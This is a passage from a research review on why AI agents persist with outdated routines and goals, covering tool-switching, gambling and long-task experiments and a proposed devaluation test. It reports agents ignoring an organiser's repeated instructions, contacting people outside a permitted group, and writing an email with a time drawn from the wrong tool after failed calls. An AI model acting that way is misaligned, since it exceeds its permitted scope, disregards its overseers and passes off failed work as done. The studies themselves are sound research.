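To calculate accuracy, Ye took the share of calls that went to the working group in each period after a possible change and multiplied these shares together. Ye also counted how often an agent kept to a single routine, meaning it used the same combination of groups on every turn of a period. The table gives these results and the share of tasks each model completed when the third group was the one that worked. Ye ran 16 sessions per model with the usual prompt and 8 with an added prompt that gave advice on switching tools.

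| Model | Periods with a single routine | Tasks completed with the third group | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 66% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 had one of the lowest accuracies but was the least rigid. It usually found the working tools but kept calling others alongside them. An agent that called one tool from every group on every turn would complete every task, but only a third of its calls would go to the working group. After two changes, its accuracy would be 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.11. Low accuracy can therefore mean an agent is hedging, which may be sensible when tools fail without warning.

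The no-shift controls support this reading. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 0.28 when the second group kept working and 0.27 when the first group returned, so the change does not explain its low score. The change did lower DeepSeek's accuracy, from 0.82 without a change to 0.41 when the first group returned and 0.38 when the third group took over.

Ye also checked whether the agents had settled on the second group before it stopped working, since an agent can't persist with a routine it never had. DeepSeek had done so in 12 of 16 sessions and Gemini in 10. In those sessions, when the agents failed to use the third group after it took over, DeepSeek always went back to the second group and Gemini did so 93 percent of the time. MiMo had settled on the second group in only 2 sessions, and Ye attributes its failures to trouble forming a routine around the working tools rather than leaving an old one.

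More experience of failure hardly helped. When the third group continued from turn 41 to the end of the session, DeepSeek completed 66 percent of tasks in the first 25 turns and 68 percent in the next 25. So many failed calls should have lowered the cached values, so the behaviour looks more like a value-free habit. A more explicit error message, saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable, barely changed the accuracy of either DeepSeek or GPT-5.5.

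One of DeepSeek's sessions suggests another explanation, which is that an agent has little reason to look for better tools if it can produce an answer and receives no complaint. In that session, DeepSeek had used the first group from the start and ignored both later changes. On the turn when the third group took over, it tried two tools, noted "All failed", took a meeting time from a tool meant for comparing time zones and wrote the email anyway. It continued this way for the remaining 24 turns of that period. Ye's scoring counts this as a failure, but the agent seems to have received no complaint about it.

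The added prompt told agents to reuse the tool that had just succeeded, to switch groups as soon as one failed, and not to mix groups. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86, but much of that increase must have come from dropping the extra calls. DeepSeek's improvement is better evidence about rigidity, because it stopped missing the third group altogether. Many people also began to plan in the two-step task only after someone explained it to them. MiMo and Gemini barely benefited, so a lack of advice was not their only difficulty.

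Drift can also depend on how well a prompt explains the purpose of a task. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) put an agent that contacted people on a company's behalf under sustained pressure to widen its audience. The agent contacted people outside the permitted group in 4 of 15 runs when the prompt specified the purpose, and in 13 of 15 when the purpose was vague. Even with a specified purpose, it drew up lists that broke the rules in every run. It usually didn't use them, so counting only completed actions would have missed most of the drift.

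### Commitment to a chosen goal

Agents may also persist with a goal they chose themselves. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave five models a game that psychologists had designed to study such persistence in people. The player fills nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, and each full net earns a point. A net can hold only one kind of animal, so switching to another kind empties it. The amounts on offer change from round to round, sometimes abruptly, and giving up a half-full net can earn more points.

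The researchers estimated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to continue. A perfect player would score 0. Healthy people averaged 3.17, meaning they held on too long. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.49) and Qwen3 32B (2.67) were similar to people, while GPT-5 (4.55) was more persistent. Centaur, the model trained on human choices, scored −1.68 because it gave up too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed animals in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each, so the researchers could not calculate a score for it.

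GPT-5 did slightly worse because of its persistence, filling 36.7 nets on average, compared with 38.6 for people and 39.0 for Gemini. But the game doesn't show that the models' own records caused their persistence. In the study's main task, where players chose which potions to learn to brew, cutting the models' record from as many as 188 rounds to as few as 12 had little effect on how the models chose their goals. Claude's fixation may therefore come from its weights, though even a short record would have contained several examples of the same choice.

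### Hours of work towards one goal

None of these experiments lasted as long as the largest jobs agents now do. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build browser games from scratch. A run typically took several hours and around a thousand model calls, and the software condensed the record several times along the way. The researchers sampled actions from each quarter of a run and had a language model judge whether each action still served the task and whether it followed the plan the agent had made before coding.

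Between 96 and 100 percent of actions served the task. On the largest games, every action sampled from GPT-6.1 Sol served the task, but the share that followed its plan fell from 100 percent in the first half of the run to 91.4 percent in the last quarter. Nearly all the unplanned work was still useful, and much of it had been approved after the agent wrote the plan. Kimi K3 had the most lapses, most often in the first quarter of a run. Most were violations of rules about how to work, such as starting to code when told only to plan.

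This is good evidence that recent agents can stay on a task for hours, and it agrees with the finding that distance from the instructions causes little drift. It is weaker evidence about outdated behaviour, because the goal never reversed and the actions in the record remained good examples to follow. GPT-6.1 Sol's departures from its plan are also encouraging, because an agent that could only repeat its routine would have kept to the plan when the task changed.

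Keeping a plan outside the model might help agents that do lose track. Arjmandi (2026) reports in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* that an agent playing a puzzle game never abandoned its plan when separate software stored it, and always did when that store was missing. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the agent without the store never saw the plan that Arjmandi judged it against, and no version completed a level.

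### Clearing the record

If the record causes the problem, deleting part of it should help. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their record already contains some, and that they stay accurate for longer when shown fewer past turns. Asking them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Hiding older turns suited this task because the models did not need information from them.

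Deletion can also backfire. When Gumaan removed a failed call and let the model try again, exact repeats became 2.6 times as common, because the model was back in the situation that had produced the mistake. An agent's actions may also have changed something outside the record. If it has damaged a file, deleting the mistake from its history leaves the file damaged and the agent unaware of the cause. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that such cleaning does harm. In the fund simulation, erasing every trace of how the agent came to buy the old holdings would not remove them from the fund.

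Summaries are a common compromise, but they don't reliably break a pattern. *DeLoop* (2026) found that agents still got stuck in loops even when their summaries were designed to preserve past actions. It proposes training the agent on the better action it eventually took to escape a loop. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 169 points in 57 long coding sessions where the software condensed the record. Changes in the assistant's persona, such as its tone and how it described itself, were about as strong afterwards as before. These were changes in manner, not goals, but they show that a tendency can survive after most of the text that produced it is gone.

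### Agents in everyday use

Few studies have observed deployed agents, and none isolates a routine that outlived its purpose. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) comes closest to a systematic count. It found drift in 160 of 449 sessions with a voice assistant for older adults, and in about 10 percent of the assistant's turns. In five of the six kinds of session, drift was rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle. That timing would fit a pattern that builds up, but the study counted any departure from the assistant's intended function, limits or procedure as drift, and it did not change the assistant's goal to see whether old behaviour continued.

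*Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) analysed real users' sessions on an agent platform, including misunderstandings and cases where users changed their minds. Outdated behaviour should appear in these situations, but the paper did not measure whether the agents persisted with the earlier request.

The AI Village, a public project in which a group of agents works on a new goal every week or few weeks, offers more vivid examples. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes it as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment. AI Digest, which runs the project, reports that the agents once abandoned a debating tournament to document supposed software bugs, even though an organiser repeatedly told them to return to the debates. Nearly half of the bugs they reported could not be reproduced. AI Digest also reports that in December 2025, when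 the agents could choose their own goals, they again began by documenting bugs, most of which were their own errors.

Documenting bugs looks like a routine that the agents carried over between assignments. They may equally have believed that the bugs were real and blocked their work, in which case reporting them was a mistaken plan rather than a routine. The account of the tournament is also a language model's summary, labelled as possibly inaccurate.

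## Testing whether a machine's persistence is a habit

A language model that keeps betting on a losing game can look like a person who can't stop gambling. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine. In the version published at NeurIPS in 2026, each game starts with $100. A bet wins 30 percent of the time and pays three times the stake, so a player gets back an average of 90 cents per dollar bet. The player can stop at any time, and the best way to keep as much money as possible is not to bet at all.

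Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it chose how much to bet, from $5 to $100. With fixed bets, the models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1 percent of games. When they chose the amount, the rate ranged from 5.4 percent for Gemma 2 9B to 72.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of this gap comes from the rules. With $10 bets, a model has to lose at least ten times to go bankrupt, and the average game lasted only two to nine rounds, depending on the model. Lee and colleagues therefore gave three of the models the same maximum bet in both versions. One version required the maximum every time, and the other allowed smaller bets. The models still went bankrupt more often when they could bet less, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum.

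To find out which part of the choice mattered, they tested Llama 3.1 8B under four rules.

| Rule | Games ending in bankruptcy | Bet again after first loss | Average bet | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game sets a $70 bet every round | 2% | 18% | $68 | 1.0 |
| The model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | $37 | 1.9 |
| The model chooses every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $31 | 15.9 |
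| The model chooses every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31 | 15.1 |

Bankruptcy became common only when the model could choose a new bet amount after each result. Its bets were no larger than when it chose the amount only once, but it always bet again after its first loss.

Another task offered a safe exit and three losing investments. Asking the models to set their own target roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19 to 36 percent. The models also tended to raise the target as they played, which postponed their planned stopping point. Counting only targets they stated outright, they did this in 25 to 37 percent of games.

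Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for this pattern of choices, which they compare with clinical criteria such as chasing losses. They do not claim that the models feel craving or withdrawal.

The pattern is not good evidence of habit either. The slot machine lost money from the start, so betting was not a routine that had paid off earlier in the game and then stopped. Some of the betting also looks goal-directed. With $66 left in the investment task, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote, "I want to reach at least $100 by the end of the game." Continuing would probably lose more money, but it was the only way to reach that target.

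Information also changed the models' behaviour. In one experiment, the instructions included a statement that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. When the models could choose their bets, this cut the bankruptcy rate from 32 to 2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15 to 0 percent for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 82 to 47 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Habit is therefore a more plausible explanation for Llama's persistence than for the other models', although such a small model may have made poor use of the advice.

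### What a comparison with patients has to show

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Marc-André Schulz and Pauline Scheuber set three conditions that a machine's behaviour must meet before it can count as evidence about a human disorder. Researchers have to show that the machine's history caused the behaviour, that only a process shared with people explains it, and that the behaviour fits one theory of that process and not its rivals.

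Researchers can establish cause more easily in a machine than in a patient, because they can compare the machine with an identical copy that did not have the same experience. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, did this with pairs of copies of a small language model. In one experiment, both copies in each pair trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. Schulz then cleared everything except the weights and trained both copies on a new task. The copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned faster in all 16 pairs.

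Other explanations are harder to rule out in a model trained on text. Its training text includes accounts of gamblers who chase their losses, and the model may do the same because that is how such accounts usually continue. The same problem affects a study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and lower again after a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts, and the models correctly predicted both changes and their approximate size. The original result therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxiety-like state or was continuing the text in a predictable way.

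Other models can make such a forecast only if they can read whatever caused the behaviour. For a tendency that training has put into the weights, Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy", a copy of the model from before that training, given the training examples or a description of them in its context. If the told copy behaves the same way, reading about the training was enough to produce the behaviour, and if it doesn't, the training probably did something more. A mismatch is weaker evidence than a failed forecast, because reading a text and training on it can have different effects anyway.

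Research on helplessness in animals shows why it matters to compare theories. In the 1960s Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs shocks that they could not stop, and most of them later failed to escape shocks that they could have avoided. The dogs might have learned that nothing they did made a difference, or passivity might be the default response to prolonged shock, which animals overcome only by learning that they have control. Decades of behavioural experiments fitted both theories. In 2005 researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while they were ending their shocks. A day later these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, which supports the default-response theory.

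Schulz and Scheuber applied their standard to 43 studies that described a machine in psychiatric terms or produced a comparable state in one. Eleven fully established that the machine's history had caused a change in its abilities or behaviour, and 25 did so partly. No study of a machine trained on text had tested whether imitation of that text could explain the result. This did not matter for nine of the 43, because the machine either had never been trained on text or received the same input in every condition. In 13 studies, the researchers' own data supported an explanation that involved no human process. Three studies compared a theory with its rivals, but none did so conclusively.

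Two language models rated the studies using a codebook that Schulz and Scheuber wrote, and no person checked the ratings. The models' classifications matched for 41 of the 43 studies, but both models could have made the same mistakes. Schulz's own experiment, one of the 43, fell short because it had no told copy.

Schulz and Scheuber consider the slot-machine experiment the closest to animal research among the studies that gave language models human-like emotions or disorders. But half of its prompts included a statement that the machine might have hidden patterns, the kind of mistaken belief the researchers were looking for. Lee and colleagues did check whether models copy a gambler in the prompt. An example game with rising bets clearly led to more bankruptcies than a cautious example in only one of six comparisons. Copying from the prompt is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the models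 could still have been imitating gamblers described in their training data.

### A devaluation test for agents

Schulz and Scheuber also describe an experiment to test whether an agent's persistence is a habit. Nobody has run it yet. It would compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour that researchers still debate in people: unusually strong habits and weak goal-directed control.

Suppose an agent can earn a gold coin by pressing left when it sees a red light, and a silver coin by pressing right when it sees a blue light. Researchers train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer. They then make gold coins worthless, either by telling each copy or by setting the reward for gold to zero in a separate phase. In the test, both lights appear but neither copy gets feedback.

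Afterwards the researchers ask which press earns which coin. They also silence the network pathway that links the lights directly to the presses, and repeat the test. The two explanations predict different results.

| What the researchers examine | Excess habit | Weak goal-directed control |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | The agent ignores devaluation only after long training | The agent ignores devaluation about equally after brief and long training |
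| Knowledge of what each action earns | Intact | Impaired |
| Silencing the cue-to-response pathway | The agent becomes sensitive to devaluation again | The agent remains insensitive |

If habit is the cause, the briefly trained copy might press left for worthless gold 5 percent of the time, and the long-trained copy 80 percent of the time. After silencing, the long-trained copy should also stop pressing for gold but keep pressing for silver. The researchers have to measure both, because silencing might damage the agent so badly that it stops pressing altogether.

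Silencing is the most informative part of the experiment for a language model. Textbooks describe how long training produces habits, so a model might show the first two results of excess habit by imitating those descriptions. Silencing changes the network while the input stays the same, so the text the agent reads can't explain any resulting difference.

The table defines weak goal-directed control too narrowly, as poor knowledge of outcomes. Patients with OCD who kept avoiding a disconnected shock knew what each warning meant as well as anyone. An agent could likewise know what its actions lead to but give that knowledge too little weight. Its learned responses would still take long training to build up, and silencing them would restore its sensitivity to devaluation. It would therefore produce every result in the excess-habit column, even though its habits were no stronger than normal.

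The agent might also be pursuing something the researchers did not devalue. A language model told that gold is worthless may keep collecting it because it interprets the task as collecting coins. It would do this after either brief or long training, with its knowledge of the outcomes intact, and silencing the habit pathway would not stop it. That combination fits neither column, so the experiment could at least detect that the persistence had another cause.

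The design doesn't distinguish cached values from value-free habits, because both predict the results in the excess-habit column. A further phase with feedback could separate them, since only cached values should fall when presses earn nothing.

Several controls would make the results easier to interpret. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goals, so a fresh copy should first show that it can choose correctly when gold is worthless from the start. The briefly trained copy must have learned the presses as well as the copy trained for longer. Another copy should receive equally long training on unrelated material, in case long training itself damages the network's ability to adapt. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a partial precedent, in which an artificial agent had between 100 and 2,000 trials of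 rewarded lever pressing before the reward stopped. But the agent then had 750 trials with feedback, so the experiment measured how it relearned and was not a devaluation test.

Passing the test would not prove that an agent plans. Carvalho and colleagues point out that an agent using the successor representation could pass it too, because devaluation changes only the rewards. Changing where the actions lead would be a stricter test.

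### When the pathways can't be separated

Silencing requires researchers to find a pathway that carries the habit and little else. This is difficult because in most current networks the same activity contributes to many functions, and activity that predicts a behaviour may not cause it. In Gemma and Llama, Lee and colleagues found a pattern of activity that partly predicted how boldly the model would bet, but strengthening it did not change the bets. They built another pattern by comparing the model's bold and cautious rounds. Removing that pattern lowered the average bet from 6.6 to 2.8 percent of the balance in Gemma, and from 21.1 to 15.9 percent in Llama. However, it influenced betting in general, and they did not trace it to a habit or a plan.

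If nobody can separate the two pathways, Schulz and Scheuber would treat the silencing result as untested. The remaining evidence for a habit would be the effect of training length and the agent's knowledge of outcomes, and they would count only results that independent models had failed to predict. They expect most such experiments on language models to be inconclusive for now. They acknowledge that this strict rule may reject some true matches and that nobody has measured how often.

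AlphaZero would be a good agent to test first, because researchers can run its network without the search and its training included no text about habits. They could then repeat the training experiment on a language model and report the model's persistence without calling it a habit.

### Where agents differ from patients

The comparison with people works best for the structure of the problem, which is that both people and agents can know an outcome is worthless and still repeat the action that earned it. If an agent's behaviour in the proposed experiment matched one explanation, that would show that the process in that explanation is enough to produce the behaviour in that agent. It would not show that patients work the same way, or which genes or brain chemistry are involved in a disorder.

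Addiction is a poorer match because agents have nothing quite like a drug. In Redish's model, cocaine distorts the prediction error itself. By contrast, the "drug" in Prasad's simulations was only a bonus added to the reward, and agents abandoned it when the bonus stopped.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* describes drug-like inputs for language models, called "euphorics", which are optimised to raise a model's "functional wellbeing". Fortune (2026) explains this as the degree to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. Such an input may change what a model does during a session, but it does not corrupt the signal that trains the weights.

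Another difference is that a person's brain keeps changing as they repeat an action, whereas developers often freeze a model's weights before people use it. An agent can then repeat an action a thousand times without strengthening the tendency in its weights. The routine can still build up in the record of the session, or in a memory file that the agent reads at the start of each new session. Schulz also points out that developers often keep training models after release. If they train on what an agent did in use, a routine from its sessions could end up in the weights.

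Copying from the record resembles a value-free habit more than a cached value, at least in small models. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models a game with ten buttons and a record of earlier presses, in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96 percent of the time, even when that button's reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14 percent of the time, close to the 10 percent expected by chance. It preferred the button with the highest reward it had seen so far, which is closer to using a cached value. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) found that a simple value-learning rule described models' choices well, so not everything models pick up in a session is value-free.

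Developers also have remedies that doctors lack. They can start a new session, restore an older version of the weights or, as Nikishin and colleagues did, reset part of a network and let it relearn. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so a bad habit in them affects all users.

### Why persistence matters without a human parallel

Fixing an agent's bad habits doesn't require a theory of OCD. An investment program that keeps buying the wrong stocks loses the same amount of money whether or not its behavior resembles that of a patient with OCD. *Bad Habits* (2023) takes this practical approach, describing agents that learn habits which work along their usual path through a task, then fail when a change in the environment forces them off it.

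An engineer mainly needs the part of the standard that concerns cause. Comparing identical copies shows whether a particular history produced the behaviour, and starting a new session shows whether the behaviour comes from the context or the weights. Schulz and Scheuber accept that safety research can stop there, since its aim is to establish whether a model is safe, not whether it works like a person.

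A human label such as "addiction" can still do harm if it leads people to the wrong remedy. Someone who believed Gemini was addicted to gambling might retrain it, when a sentence about the odds would have prevented nearly all of its bankruptcies. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that many studies of human-like failings in AI, such as deception and sycophancy, need stronger evidence before people rely on them for decisions about deployment or regulation.

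Persistence can also be useful, because it may protect good behaviour from later training. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that has learned from people to follow a rule and then enters training that rewards only finishing the task. In this model, the more experience the agent has of following the rule, the longer the later training takes to reverse that behaviour.

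Suppose an agent chooses each action in proportion to how often that action has been rewarded, and people have rewarded it 100 times for following a rule and never for breaking it. After 10 rewards for breaking the rule, the agent would break it about 9 percent of the time, and after 100 it would do so half the time. If it had instead been rewarded 1,000 times for following the rule, it would break the rule about 1 percent of the time after 10 rewards for doing so, and half the time after 1,000. Even a long history of rewards for following the rule therefore doesn't prevent occasional violations, and Brennan and colleagues find that it protects less if the agent forgets its older experience. Their experiments with small neural networks suggest that memory matters there too, but do not establish that deployed language models learn this way.
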